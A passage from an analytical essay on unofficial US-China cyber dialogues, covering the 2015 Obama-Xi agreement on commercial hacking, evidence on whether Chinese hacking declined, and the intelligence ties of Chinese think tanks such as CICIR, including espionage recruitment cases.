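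EastWest Institute's *Cyber Detente Between the United States and China* proposed a joint public study of the economic damage that criminals could do by attacking the infrastructure on which both countries depended. It also proposed bringing China into the G8's round-the-clock contact network for high-tech crime, so that each government could more easily tell an attack by criminals from an attack by the other state. A third proposal was for officials to work out a common understanding of espionage. The paper links to a Chinese translation by a centre at the National University of Defense Technology, a military university in Changsha, so at least some people in the Chinese military establishment took an interest.

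Rauscher and Zhou moved on to a harder subject, which they called harmful hacking. According to EastWest Institute's *Harmful Hacking and Other Cyber Challenges* (2013), they released the summary of a second report in November 2013 after two years' work, with ten recommendations on the subject. The institute also reported that the New York Times editorial board had recommended the spam report as reading for Presidents Obama and Xi before their first meeting that year. That was good publicity, but it does not show whether either president or his staff read the report.

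According to Route Fifty's *Can't the United States and China just get along in cyberspace?* (2013), the new report avoided the main dispute, which was who was attacking whom, and did not suggest that either side should stop. It advised both countries to accept that spies would go after national security targets online, as they do elsewhere, and to defend themselves properly instead of complaining after a breach. It also proposed setting apart humanitarian computer systems, much as the laws of war protect hospitals.

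Rauscher and Zhou's tenth recommendation in *Frank Communication and Sensible Cooperation to Stem Harmful Hacking* came closest to the spam project. It called for a neutral organiser to set up a joint group of technical experts from outside government. The experts would practise responding to international incidents and analysing them, and would brief agencies in both countries. Rauscher and Zhou warned that political quarrels could make things worse if governments alone did the talking.

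Six months later, the United States indicted the five PLA officers, which set off a political quarrel. Because the report blamed nobody, it had little to offer once the United States was prosecuting Chinese soldiers.

The institute closed on 31 January 2021. In a statement published by the Atlantic Council (2021), it attributed the closure to the pandemic and financial difficulties. Four organisations took over its programmes. The Stimson Center in Washington took on a dialogue between American and Chinese military figures, and the George H. W. Bush Foundation for U.S.-China Relations took on one between political party leaders. The cyber work went to Observer Research Foundation America, the Washington offshoot of an Indian think tank, but by then that work concerned developing countries and the security of technology supply chains. The statement does not mention the Chinese partnership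 on spam and hacking.

### Three later projects

Harvard's Belfer Center and the China Institute for International Strategic Studies also tried to avoid accusations in their dialogue. At their second meeting, in April 2019, 20 people discussed how their governments and companies would respond to a third party's cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The Belfer Center's *U.S.-China Cybersecurity Group Explores Mutual Interests, Goals* names General Hao Yeli among the Chinese participants, and company representatives came from both countries, so the group partly matched the mix of participants that Austin and Gady wanted.

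As in the first CSIS–CICIR exercise, neither side had to answer for the attack. The Harvard group also discussed open disputes between the two countries, including those over the telecoms company Huawei and intellectual property theft, but it chose to write about a shared worry, the spread of malicious software. Voo, the project's research director, was to start designing a joint framework on this before an August meeting in Shanghai. The announcements of the April meeting describe only a plan, so they don't show that the framework was finished.

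Adam Segal and the Chinese scholar Tang Lan completed a joint paper for *U.S.-China Relations in Strategic Domains*, edited by Tanner and Wang (2016), whose American and Chinese contributors met in Beijing and Honolulu. Segal and Tang wanted the two governments to build on their September 2015 agreement with specific work against cybercrime and commercial espionage, and to take joint measures to keep cyber weapons away from non-state groups. They also urged leaders not to suspend talks on rules of behaviour when relations became tense. China had done this in 2014, so a Chinese scholar's endorsement of this advice is notable, though it did not commit her government.

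In 2021, the Carnegie Endowment and scholars in Shanghai produced a joint paper, by Levite, Perkovich and colleagues, on cyber threats to nuclear command systems. If one country breaks into a military network to spy, and that network also carries nuclear orders, the other country may discover the intrusion during a crisis and be unable to tell whether it is meant to read messages or block them. If the second country fears it is about to lose control of its weapons, it may feel pressure to use them early.

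The Chinese partner, a research centre in Shanghai, had close links to people who work on these risks professionally. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) lists the PLA National Defense University among the centre's founders. Even so, Jiang (2026) writes in a policy brief on nuclear risk that the points the dialogue raised "were not reflected in US-China policy outcomes".

### Does agreement on an easy problem lead to agreement on a hard one?

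Rauscher used a baseball analogy at the House hearing to argue for working on easy problems. Home runs are rare and many batters strike out trying for one, but a team that keeps hitting singles still scores. He thought small successes would change the tone between the two countries and give both the confidence to attempt more. Tanner and Wang attribute a similar argument to Segal and Tang, who hoped work against cybercrime and cyberterrorism could lead to wider trust.

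Something like this did happen inside the EastWest project. After their work on spam, the same two leaders produced a second joint text, on hacking, which they might not have managed as strangers. But Austin and Gady mention that the institute had been raising military questions in private meetings since 2009, while the spam work was still under way. Those conversations may have helped as much as the spam report did.

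The effect is much harder to find outside the group. Police cooperation ought to have been a good test, since both governments say they want to catch criminals. The FBI opened an office in China in 2002, and China has kept a police representative at its embassy in Washington for years. Yet EastWest Institute's *The U.S.-China Cyber Standoff* calls the resulting cooperation on cybercrime "episodic" and says that the offices had clearly failed to bridge the gap between the two countries. That judgement is significant because the institute's own approach had been to start small.

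One likely reason is that spam was an easier problem to work on together. The spam report describes a single Chinese-American team playing against a common opponent, but in state hacking each country is the other's opponent, and practice at fighting spammers does not change that. Engineers at Comcast or Tencent could help their companies close port 25, but they could not call off an intelligence service. Including more soldiers, as Austin and Gady proposed, would at least have brought the talks closer to the people who could.

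The Carnegie paper raises another doubt, because its authors agreed on a joint text about nuclear command without first writing one about spam. They were specialists, and some may have known each other from earlier talks, so the case does not prove that trust is unnecessary. It does suggest that scholars can agree on paper about both easy and hard subjects, and that the difficulty comes when governments have to act.

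James Lewis, who sat beside Rauscher at the U.S. House of Representatives hearing, recommended tackling espionage directly. He wanted Washington to tell Beijing plainly what it considered responsible behaviour, get allies to say the same, and prepare sanctions in case persuasion failed. He said this approach had worked on the spread of weapons in the 1990s and would take years. Rauscher's theory implies that concessions on espionage should follow a period of growing cooperation on lesser matters, while Lewis's implies that they should follow pressure.

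## Did the unofficial talks help bring about the 2015 cyber agreement?

In September 2015 President Xi promised that China would not hack foreign companies to help its own. Chinese participants in the unofficial talks had refused for years even to discuss whether such hacking was legitimate, so his promise is a good test of the theories that Rauscher and Lewis presented at the 2013 House hearing. Most of the evidence supports Lewis, who recommended plain demands backed by the threat of sanctions. The unofficial talks may have helped with the form of the agreement, but there is little sign that they produced its main promise.

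### From the working group to the threat of sanctions

In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published evidence linking a PLA unit to more than a hundred intrusions in 20 sectors of the US economy. The two governments opened their cyber working group that year, and hacking was the main subject when Obama met Xi in California in June. Just before they met, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, began releasing documents about American hacking abroad, including in China. Harold and colleagues write that the leaks made it harder for Washington to persuade others that spying on governments is different from stealing from companies. China denied doing either, and the official talks achieved little.

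On 19 May 2014 the US Department of Justice charged five PLA officers with hacking five companies and a trade union. They were the first foreign officials to face US charges for commercial cyber espionage, according to *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by Mandiant's owner, FireEye. Prosecutors said the officers took piping designs from Westinghouse, cost and cash-flow figures from SolarWorld, and emails about trade disputes from the United Steelworkers. Every victim was either a business partner of Chinese companies or their opponent in a trade dispute. China then left the working group, which never met again.

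Washington then increased the pressure. On 1 April 2015 Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the assets of people and organisations behind serious cyberattacks. In June the public learned of a breach at the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the US government's staff records. *China, US hold talks to bridge cybersecurity differences* (Shih, 2016) puts the number of people affected at more than 22 million. The White House did not publicly blame China, though many others did.

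That summer the two governments' annual Strategic and Economic Dialogue ended with 127 listed outcomes. None was an agreement on cyberspace, according to Segal's *Was There Progress on Cyber at the U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue?* (2015). Both sides called for some kind of code of conduct, but China said it would restart the working group only if the United States dropped the charges against the five officers.

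By the end of August, American newspapers were reporting that the administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies. Meng Jianzhu, China's de facto security chief, came to the United States to discuss hacking before Xi's state visit. On 16 September, Obama was still telling business leaders that the planned measures would show China "this is not just a matter of us being mildly upset". He and Xi announced an agreement on 25 September.

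### What the two presidents agreed

The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) lists the commitments on cybersecurity:

- Each side should respond in good time when the other asks for information or help concerning malicious cyber activity. Within the limits of their own laws and international obligations, both will help when asked to look into cybercrimes, gather electronic evidence or curb malicious activity that comes from their own territory. They will also tell each other how the investigations are going, as appropriate.
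- Neither government will "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking, if the aim is to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. Trade secrets and other confidential business information count as intellectual property here.
- Both will work to identify and promote appropriate norms of state behaviour in cyberspace. They welcome the July 2015 report of the UN group of governmental experts, and will set up a senior experts group to continue the discussion.
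- They will hold a high-level dialogue on cybercrime, first by the end of 2015 and then twice a year. A Chinese minister leads one side, and the US secretary of homeland security and attorney general lead the other. The Ministry of State Security and the FBI both take part. The dialogue reviews how quickly and how well each side has answered the other's requests.
- They will set up a hotline for problems that come up in answering those requests.

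The promise about theft is narrower than it appears. Harold and colleagues point out that a government may still steal from a company as long as it does not pass the results to commercial firms. An essay published by the Observer Research Foundation in India identified two more loopholes. Much stolen technology has both military and commercial uses, so a government can say it took the files for national security. The word "knowingly" in the promise might also encourage a state to leave the hacking to criminals or other proxies. The promise would also have allowed the Office of Personnel Management breach, which had caused much of the anger in Washington, because it was ordinary spying on a government.

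The two sides did not agree on any way to check compliance, and Xi did not have to admit to such hacking, which China had always denied. Even so, China soon made a similar agreement with Britain, and the G20 countries accepted the same rule in November 2015.

### Pressure from Washington

A senior American official credited the threat of sanctions, saying that Beijing made its promise after Washington had threatened a "significant sanctions package" (Ching 2016, *US Focusing Intently on China's Cyber Commitments*). The dates fit this account, although officials like to believe that their own toughness worked. After the summit, a few Chinese contacts also gave Harold and colleagues the impression that China's leaders thought they had gained some respite from sanctions.

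China was in a poor position to test whether the United States was bluffing about sanctions. The Shanghai stock market had fallen sharply that summer, and China depended more on exports to the United States than the United States did on exports to China. A Chinese delegate to the February 2015 CSIS–CICIR session had remarked that America was the only country nobody could effectively sanction. China also wanted to protect the visit. Some Americans wanted Obama to cancel it or downgrade it to a working meeting, and sanctions in the weeks before would probably have wrecked it.

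Harold and colleagues' interviews in Beijing in May add some support. A few interviewees called the April sanctions order hostile and said it was another barrier to talks. Four months later, the order was still in force, the officers were still under indictment and the threat was much more specific, yet China agreed to new talks and to the American wording on theft. The interviewees were either wrong about how their government would react or bargaining.

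But the threat of sanctions in 2015 cannot explain why Chinese hacking of American companies seems to have begun falling more than a year earlier.

### Changes inside China

Xi began taking control of China's hackers well before the summit. FireEye's report notes that he made himself head of a new leading group on internet security in February 2014. His anti-corruption campaign also targeted soldiers and officials who used state resources for their own purposes, which could include hacking for a company on the side. At the end of 2015 he reorganised the PLA and moved its cyber operations into a new Strategic Support Force. ORF's essay adds that these reforms were meant to prepare the army to fight wars, a goal that stealing company secrets does little to advance.

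Harold and colleagues suggest two further reasons Beijing might have wanted to stop the thefts. Freelance hackers could turn on Chinese companies or even the government, and an international promise gave the leadership more authority to rein them in. The thefts may also have been disappointing, because a stolen design is of limited use to a company that lacks the skill to make the product. The charges against the five officers fit the second reason, since they mostly concern stolen pricing information, emails and legal strategy, and little technology.

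If either suggestion is right, Xi gave up something that mattered less to him than to the Americans. That would explain why he agreed so quickly after years of denial, but not why he made the promise in Washington that September, when he could have disciplined his hackers at home and said nothing. The threat of sanctions explains the timing better, and the reforms help explain why he was willing to make the concession.

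### What the unofficial talks may have added

The best evidence that people outside government contributed to the agreement comes from the same Beijing interviews. The three RAND researchers met more than 30 Chinese academics, think-tank analysts, military officers and officials. They asked what it would take to restart negotiations, what the talks could achieve, what would keep them going and what China wanted from the United States.

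Many interviewees seemed genuinely outraged by the indictment. One senior figure said that the United States should kneel and beg forgiveness, as the West German leader Willy Brandt had done. But some people at think tanks linked to the government and the military suggested that the two countries set up a new dialogue, with a different name from the Cyber Working Group and outside the Strategic and Economic Dialogue. China could then return to talks without going back on its word, and the United States would not have to drop the charges.

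This is close to what happened. The dialogue that Obama and Xi announced had a new name and new ministries in charge, and the charges remained in place. The Diplomat's *US, China Open New High-Level Cyber Talks* described it as a replacement for the old working group and an upgrade. The two governments also had a memorandum or some confidence-building measures ready for the September summit, as many interviewees had hoped.

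The match is suggestive because the proposal was fairly specific and came from people close to the Chinese state. An American negotiator who heard it in May would have learned that Beijing's public condition was less rigid than it sounded. But the idea could easily have reached the negotiators in other ways. Jeh Johnson, the US secretary of homeland security, met Guo Shengkun, China's minister of public security, in Beijing in April, a month before the interviews. They agreed to work on online child sexual exploitation, money laundering and the spread of weapons, and later led their sides of the new dialogue. The governments may have just built on a conversation that was already going well.

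The idea was also easy to think of. That summer Segal pointed out that officials were discussing cyber issues on the sidelines of other meetings and could expand those discussions without formally restarting the working group. Analysts at a state-linked institute might also have heard the proposal from Chinese officials and passed it on to see how Americans would react. In that case the interviews would have been useful for conveying a message from Beijing, but the unofficial experts would not have originated the proposal.

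Harold and colleagues do not claim any influence on the agreement, and they had little reason to play it down, since members of the team had taken part in all nine CSIS–CICIR sessions up to then. They write that the agreement surprised them and may have surprised the people they had interviewed. A postscript to their study lists possible explanations, including American pressure, the declining value of stolen secrets and Beijing's wish to control its hackers, but not the unofficial talks. Their interviews were research for the study, not a session of a dialogue, so even if the suggestion clearly reached the White House, that would be little evidence that the CSIS–CICIR series had any influence.

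The content of the agreement is a stronger reason to doubt that the talks helped. The interviews had gone best on the proposed promise not to attack critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The researchers wanted it to rule out spying as well, because a defender who finds an intruder in a power company's network cannot easily tell spying from preparation for an attack. On commercial espionage, the interviewees could name almost nothing that China wanted in return for stopping. One senior interviewee thought spying for national security was worse than spying for profit. Yet four months later the presidents made a direct promise on commercial espionage, while on critical infrastructure they only welcomed a UN report that said states should not damage it.

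The unofficial sessions could have helped more generally by making the American distinction between two kinds of spying familiar in Beijing. Chinese officials who attended would have needed no explanation of it in September. But American officials had been making the same point in private for years, and Obama sent his treasury secretary to China in 2013 to repeat it. A negotiator might be able to say which of these conversations mattered, but none of the accounts of the agreement quotes one who credits the think tanks.

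### Did the hacking stop?

FireEye tried to measure the change by reviewing the activity of 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or in support of the Chinese state. It drew on its investigations for hacked clients, its monitoring service and data from its security products. It counted a compromise whenever a group remotely entered a victim's network. From early 2013 to the middle of 2016 it found 262 compromises, 182 in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries or territories.

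The monthly count of active compromises fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The decline began in earnest in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The count dropped again just before Xi's visit, which FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged to avoid bad publicity. FireEye concluded that the agreement was "one point amongst dramatic changes" and not a turning point.

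FireEye's finding deserves some trust, because a company that sells protection against hackers has little to gain from reporting that there are fewer of them. Its explanation for the decline is less neutral. FireEye lists public exposure of Chinese hacking among the causes, and its subsidiary Mandiant had published the most famous exposure.

FireEye's count is also limited because it mainly covers the company's customers, and a group that has become better at hiding looks the same as one that has stopped. The total also doesn't separate commercial theft from other spying. In early 2016, for example, hackers returned to an American software company they had previously broken into and looked at files on navigation projects but did not remove any. Navigation technology can be useful for airlines or missiles, and FireEye says it is hard to classify such a case without knowing who ends up using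 the data.

Other evidence was mixed at first. In November 2015 Bill Evanina, the head of US counterintelligence, said he had seen no indication that anything had changed. But the following June, Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that American security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise. A senior Justice Department official confirmed later that month that the attacks had become less frequent but more focused.

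Part of the fall may have come from a change in who was doing the hacking. Current and former American officials told the Washington Post that the PLA had greatly reduced its hacking of companies after the 2014 indictment. Dmitri Alperovitch, of the security company CrowdStrike, said that most intrusions now came from groups he believed to be the Ministry of State Security or its contractors. Since the PLA began cutting back soon after the charges, the indictment may have had more effect than the agreement, even though it damaged the talks. Given the FireEye figures, The Diplomat's 2017 commentary *How Are US-China Cyber Relations Progressing?* seems too harsh in saying that little had come of the charges except anger abroad.

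According to Segal, the improvement lasted until October 2017, when reports suggested that Chinese hackers were targeting technologies with both military and civilian uses, along with some civil society groups. The loophole described in ORF's essay had become a practical problem. In December 2018, the US Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a hacking campaign against companies in many countries and said they had worked with the Ministry of State Security. American officials accused Beijing of breaking its 2015 commitments.

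### The email address and the hotline

The agreement also had a more modest result, a working address to which each government could send complaints, which took almost nine months to set up. When the two sides met in June 2016, they had only temporary email addresses and were still working on permanent ones, according to Dark Reading's *US, China Agree To Set Up A Cyber Hotline* (2016). Some people made fun of this.

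By January 2017, however, Chinese participants in the tenth CSIS–CICIR session were saying that the channel had handled more than 2,000 incidents, Segal reported for CFR. Most involved botnets (networks of hijacked computers), counterfeit websites or website vulnerabilities. If the count began in June, that is nine or ten a day, which suggests routine notices between technicians, much like the spam reports that Rauscher and Zhou had wanted email providers to exchange. The number comes only from the Chinese side, and nobody said how many of the problems were fixed.

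Formal police requests were far less common. *China, US improve cooperation in cybersecurity* (Chen, 2016) reports that over the previous year China had asked for help with ten cybercrime cases and the United States with nine. An unnamed Chinese official told Chen that the two countries might still face confrontation without the dialogue, and praised the hotline for reducing miscalculation. China's Ministry of Public Security had announced in August 2016 that the hotline was running, so it had been open for less than four months by then.

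The governments held two ministerial meetings a year, as scheduled, until the end of 2016. At the second meeting, they agreed to cooperate first on commercial theft and then on child pornography, terrorist use of the internet, email fraud and online gun trafficking, according to the Department of Justice's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016). At the third, they said they intended to give each other timely help with incidents affecting critical infrastructure, according to the outcome text published by China Daily (2016).

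| Date | Meeting | Main results | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2015, Washington | First ministerial dialogue | Guidelines for requesting help | ORF |
| May 2016 | Senior experts group | Discussion of international law and norms | Ching |
| June 2016, Beijing | Second ministerial dialogue | Hotline procedures, plan for a second joint exercise | Department of Justice |
| December 2016, Washington | Third ministerial dialogue | Hotline launch welcomed, meeting with technology companies planned | China Daily |
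| 2017 | First Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue | Continuation under President Trump | The Diplomat |

The senior experts group was the closest official equivalent of the CSIS–CICIR talks, since it dealt with rules for states. Wang Qun, an arms-control official at the Foreign Ministry, led the Chinese side. ORF's essay argued that the group needed PLA members to reduce the risk that one side would mistake the other's spying for preparation for an attack.

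### Official contacts after 2016

At the third ministerial meeting, the two governments planned a fourth in China for 2017. In April 2017, Trump and Xi instead agreed to hold four new dialogues, one of which combined law enforcement and cybersecurity. That dialogue was first held later that year, and neither government appears to have announced a second round. Segal wrote in November 2017 that the US military also wanted to talk to the PLA about cyberspace, even if they began with a "gentle agenda" of explaining their objectives and missions. The Chinese side replied that the two countries should make full use of the channels they already had.

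Two later disputes were about hacking that the 2015 promise on theft did not cover. In 2023 Microsoft and American government agencies exposed Volt Typhoon, a group that they say works for the Chinese state and broke into American critical infrastructure. The agencies believe it was preparing to disrupt those systems in a crisis. The following year news emerged of Salt Typhoon, a group that the United States says broke into telecoms companies to spy for China. Beijing denies responsibility for both.

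Salt Typhoon looks like traditional espionage, which the United States had never asked China to give up. Volt Typhoon is close to the danger that prompted the RAND researchers' proposal on critical infrastructure. In May 2015, the month of the Beijing interviews, China and Russia announced a promise not to attack each other in cyberspace, so Beijing did not object to such promises in principle. No one can know whether a similar promise to the United States would have kept Volt Typhoon out, but this idea from outside government might have been worth more to Washington than the proposal that resembled the new dialogue.

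By September 2026 cyberattacks were back on the official agenda as part of the talks on AI. Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026) reported that Washington wanted to discuss cooperation on monitoring attacks directed by AI. *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026) noted that the talks now had an agenda and a lead negotiator. Trump and Xi then met in Washington for two days but reached no formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two countries had agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The hotline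 that Obama and Xi promised in September 2015 took eleven months to open.

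## Who were the Chinese participants, and what do their ties to the state imply?

CICIR, CSIS's partner in the cyber talks, is affiliated with the Ministry of State Security (MSS). CrowdStrike came to suspect the MSS and its contractors of most Chinese hacking. Some Americans think talks with such a partner benefit Chinese intelligence, while others think a partner without such ties would hardly be worth meeting.

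### The evidence on CICIR

The fullest public account of CICIR is the Open Source Center's *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011). The centre, a US intelligence unit that studied foreign media, finished the profile in August 2011, three months after the fourth CSIS–CICIR session, but did not release it. *Chinese Think Tank Profiled by DNI Open Source Center* (Steven Aftergood, 2011) reports that the profile became public only through an unauthorised disclosure. The profile relies entirely on published sources, some much better than others.

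The profile draws partly on CICIR's own website, which listed 380 researchers and administrators, 150 of them research fellows or associate fellows. According to the website, CICIR sent its findings to "relevant government departments" and took on research for the government. The website did not mention the MSS, but in January 2009 *Liaowang*, a journal published by the state news agency Xinhua, described CICIR as "subordinate" to the ministry. This is the best evidence in the profile, because an official Chinese journal had no obvious reason to make it up.

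The careers of CICIR's presidents also suggest ties to the Ministry of State Security (MSS). Hong Kong newspapers reported that Geng Huichang, who became minister in 2007, had run CICIR from 1990 to 1993. The analysts found no other senior MSS official who had worked there, but the Global Taiwan Institute's *Personnel Changes at the PRC’s Organs for Taiwan Intelligence Analysis* names Lu Zhongwei, a former CICIR president who was a deputy minister in 2011 and 2012. It also mentions reports that Yuan Peng, another former president, became a deputy minister by early 2023, possibly under a new name. Nobody has independently confirmed those reports. Yuan had earlier been a visiting scholar at the Brookings Institution and the Atlantic Council.

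The evidence for CICIR's exact place in the ministry is weaker. *Cheng Ming*, a Hong Kong magazine that tends to sensationalise, called CICIR the ministry's Eighth Bureau. *Chien Shao*, a similar magazine, agreed that CICIR did intelligence research for the ministry but said it had been the eighth bureau of an older party department. It said the ministry's present Eighth Bureau follows and arrests foreign spies.

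The Washington Times (2011), which first reported on the profile, repeated the Eighth Bureau claim without mentioning the disagreement about it. It also reported that most of CICIR's work involved spying on the United States and providing analysis, citing a figure of 60 per cent. In the profile, that figure is the share of articles in CICIR's English-language journal that were about the United States.

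### Is CICIR a bureau of the ministry?

In *China's International Relations Think Tanks* (2002), the American scholar David Shambaugh wrote that the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) answered to both the Ministry of State Security and the Communist Party's Foreign Affairs Office. The ministry provided most of CICIR's funding, but CICIR mainly served the Foreign Affairs Leading Group, the senior leaders who coordinated foreign policy.

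The Open Source Center quoted Shambaugh as arguing that CICIR is essentially a "Soviet-style intelligence organ", but his claim was conditional. He wrote that CICIR would stay one as long as the ministry paid most of its bills and the leading group remained its principal customer. He thought it had not decided whether to be an intelligence agency, a more independent think tank or something in between. He also warned against dismissing Chinese think tanks as propagandists, because they did serious professional research.

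Peter Mattis (2016) called CICIR an "MSS bureau" in *Chinese Human Intelligence Operations against the United States*, his testimony to a commission that advises Congress. CICIR's former partner, CSIS, describes it as "affiliated with" the ministry in some entries on a website of translated Chinese writing and as "a bureau of" the ministry in others.

There is good evidence that CICIR is subordinate to the ministry but less evidence that it is formally a bureau, though its status may have changed since Shambaugh wrote. The formal status matters less than it seems to, because such institutes, according to Mattis, mostly just read open sources and draw people out in conversation. He adds that intelligence officers posing as academics have occasionally run secret agents. The typical CICIR researcher is therefore probably an analyst who writes for the ministry and the party leadership. An American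 who talks to one can expect the ministry to get a report, whether or not CICIR is formally a bureau.

### How close are the other hosts to the state?

Shambaugh found that, with one possible exception, every Chinese think tank on international relations worked under a government ministry, a party department or the PLA. It is therefore more useful to ask which part of the state a host answers to than whether it has state ties.

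| Chinese host | American partner | Closest known tie | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CICIR | CSIS | Ministry of State Security; party foreign-affairs staff | Open Source Center; Shambaugh |
| China Institute for International Strategic Studies | Harvard's Belfer Center | PLA intelligence | Shambaugh; Mattis |
| CACDA | NTI | Foreign Ministry | Santoro |
| Shanghai Institutes for International Studies | Carnegie Endowment | Shanghai city government | Shambaugh |
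| Internet Society of China | EastWest Institute | National computer emergency response team, through Zhou Yonglin | EastWest Institute |

Harvard's partner was about as close to military intelligence as CICIR is to civilian intelligence. Shambaugh called the partner entirely a military organ, and Mattis lists both it and CICIR as think tanks run by Chinese intelligence.

CACDA is harder to classify. Its main tie is to the Foreign Ministry, but the Open Source Center recorded that Yang Mingjie, then a vice-president of CICIR, was also a director of CACDA. He became president of CICIR in 2023. A tie to the Foreign Ministry therefore doesn't rule out a connection to the MSS, though Yang's role doesn't make CACDA an intelligence body, since he is an arms-control specialist and an obvious choice for its board.

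Universities such as Tianjin and Peking are further from the security services but cannot keep their officials out. Zhu Feng, a professor of international relations at Nanjing University, said that when a national security official comes to his office, "I have no way to kick them out" (Jane Perlez, *FBI Bars Some China Scholars From Visiting the U.S. Over Spying Fears*, 2019).

Researchers may speak more candidly when they are based farther from Beijing. Shambaugh found researchers at the Shanghai institute more open than those in Beijing, who often repeated the party line.

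### American participants with government ties

Some American participants also had ties to the state. US diplomats, defence officials and intelligence agency staff had a chance for informal contact at the 2011 exercises, according to the Guardian report republished by the Mail & Guardian. The State Department would not say which officials took part. In December 2010 David Gompert, who had recently been acting director of national intelligence, and another American visited CICIR's president to discuss strategic relations, space and cybersecurity.

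Unnamed US officials told The Washington Times that the CIA also paid American consultants to visit CICIR every year. If so, both intelligence services were using the contact to learn about the other side. Still, CSIS could refuse to help the CIA, an option CICIR hardly has with the MSS.

### The case for meeting state-linked experts

The argument that these participants are valuable because of their ties has four premises.

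1. Independent Chinese experts on foreign policy are scarce. If Shambaugh is right about the think tanks, an American who will meet only independent ones has almost nobody to meet.
2. State-linked institutes pass on what they hear. CICIR had internal and classified channels to government readers. Shambaugh saw how fast such reporting can be when he gave a talk at a Xinhua research centre and visited another institute the next day. The staff there already had a full typed record of it, marked for internal use.
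3. They also carry messages outwards, including some that Beijing can't send officially. A leaked US embassy cable from December 2009 quotes Yang Mingjie as saying that significant American nuclear cuts would put pressure on China to be more open about its own weapons, and might slow their modernisation.
4. Somebody with power pays attention to what the institutes report.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Shambaugh thought CICIR had been losing influence since the mid-1990s, partly because the Foreign Ministry had come to dominate foreign policy. He also found that Chinese ministries shared little research with one another, so a message given to one institute might never reach the right office. CICIR's position has probably improved since then. Sheena Chestnut Greitens (2025), in *Counter-Espionage and State Security*, writes that CICIR houses China's flagship research institute on Xi's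 concept of state security. That role may not give it influence, though, because leaders can ask an institute to explain their ideas without wanting its advice.

In NPR's *Visas Are The Newest Weapon In U.S.-China Rivalry*, Jerome Cohen, a scholar of Chinese law at New York University, said he valued Zhu Feng as a contact because China's Foreign Ministry, military and intelligence services valued Zhu too. Cohen recalled that around 1970 he had to travel to Ottawa to talk to a Chinese ambassador, because neither side could visit the other's country.

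### The case against

Because Chinese participants report to the state, critics point out that they might also pass on information useful to its intelligence services. Mattis says foreign visitors supply unpublished background and gossip from their country's policy community, and that the gossip helps an intelligence service choose its targets. An American who mentions over lunch that a colleague is unhappy at work or short of money may give away much more than one who explains Washington's position on hacking, which Washington wants Beijing to know.

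Former officials, who make up a large part of many Track II delegations, are in the most danger of being recruited, because their experience is useful to a recruiter as well as in a dialogue. Mattis notes that retired officials no longer go through background checks, yet they know how their government makes decisions and can identify and assess former colleagues.

Critics also say that the Chinese participants repeat approved positions as if they were private views. John Tkacik, a former State Department intelligence official, told The Washington Times that American universities and think tanks took CICIR's views at face value. He believed CICIR gave foreigners off-the-record insights to shape their opinion of China's foreign policy. Unnamed officials told the newspaper that some of CICIR's disinformation had ended up in CIA reports.

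Yang's remark about nuclear weapons illustrates the difficulty. It may have been a genuine signal from Beijing or an attempt to encourage the United States to disarm, and the embassy officials who heard it could not easily tell which. Larry Wortzel, a former US military intelligence officer, was less worried than Tkacik. He found CICIR's staff professional and good at explaining the thinking behind party decisions, though they did not discuss internal matters.

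Repeating the official line does little harm when listeners recognise it, as Segal and other Americans did at the CSIS–CICIR sessions. Recruitment is a more serious risk, and court records provide evidence of it.

### Prosecutions involving think-tank cover

In February 2017 a recruiter contacted Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, on a social media site. Mallory then flew to Shanghai and met a man who said he worked for the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, a large and respected research institution. According to Stephen Green's *Criminal Complaint* (2017), the FBI's sworn account of the case, Mallory wrote two short papers on US policy, took $25,000 in cash over two trips and came home with a device for secret messages. The FBI found three classified documents on the device. A court later sentenced Mallory to 20 years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former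 CIA Officer Sentenced to Prison for Espionage*.

Green added that Shanghai's state security bureau used academy employees to spot and assess possible recruits, and that bureau officers had posed as academy staff. Mattis wrote in *Everything We Know about China's Secretive State Security Bureau* (The National Interest, 2017) that MSS units across China commonly use local academies of social sciences in this way.

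In 2015 Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean doctoral student, gave a talk on Southeast Asian politics at an academic event in Beijing. Afterwards people who claimed to represent Chinese think tanks offered him money for political reports, and he came to understand that at least four of them were intelligence operatives. One of them later asked him for non-public information on subjects that included artificial intelligence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Offense*, whose facts Yeo accepted. He spent the first half of 2019 in Washington, going to think-tank events to find Americans who would write papers for him. He pleaded guilty in July 2020 to working as an undeclared foreign agent and was sentenced to 14 months in prison, according to the department's *Singaporean National Sentenced to 14 Months in Prison*.

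Neither man was recruited through an established dialogue like the one between CSIS and CICIR, although a successful recruitment through one might never become public. The cases show that Chinese intelligence uses the names of think tanks, and that a single lecture can be enough to start an approach.

An intelligence service also has easier ways to find people. Yeo told investigators that one fake job advertisement brought him more than 400 CVs, most of them from Americans with security clearances. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a US counterintelligence agency warned current and former officials in April 2025 about recruiters posing as think tanks and consulting firms. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) reported that a supposed Singaporean consultant had offered $10,000 to a staff member of the House committee on China. FDD said the evidence did not firmly tie the fake websites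 it had studied to Chinese intelligence.

### Visas and the counter-espionage law

The US response affected genuine scholars too. Perlez reported in April 2019 that the US government had cancelled or put under review the visas of as many as 30 Chinese academics and policy experts over the previous year. Zhu Feng lost his in January 2018, when two FBI agents stopped him at an airport gate in Los Angeles and crossed out the visa page in his passport. By his account, they had earlier used an academic trip to look for a source, asking him which of his colleagues were close to Chinese intelligence, and he had declined to cooperate.

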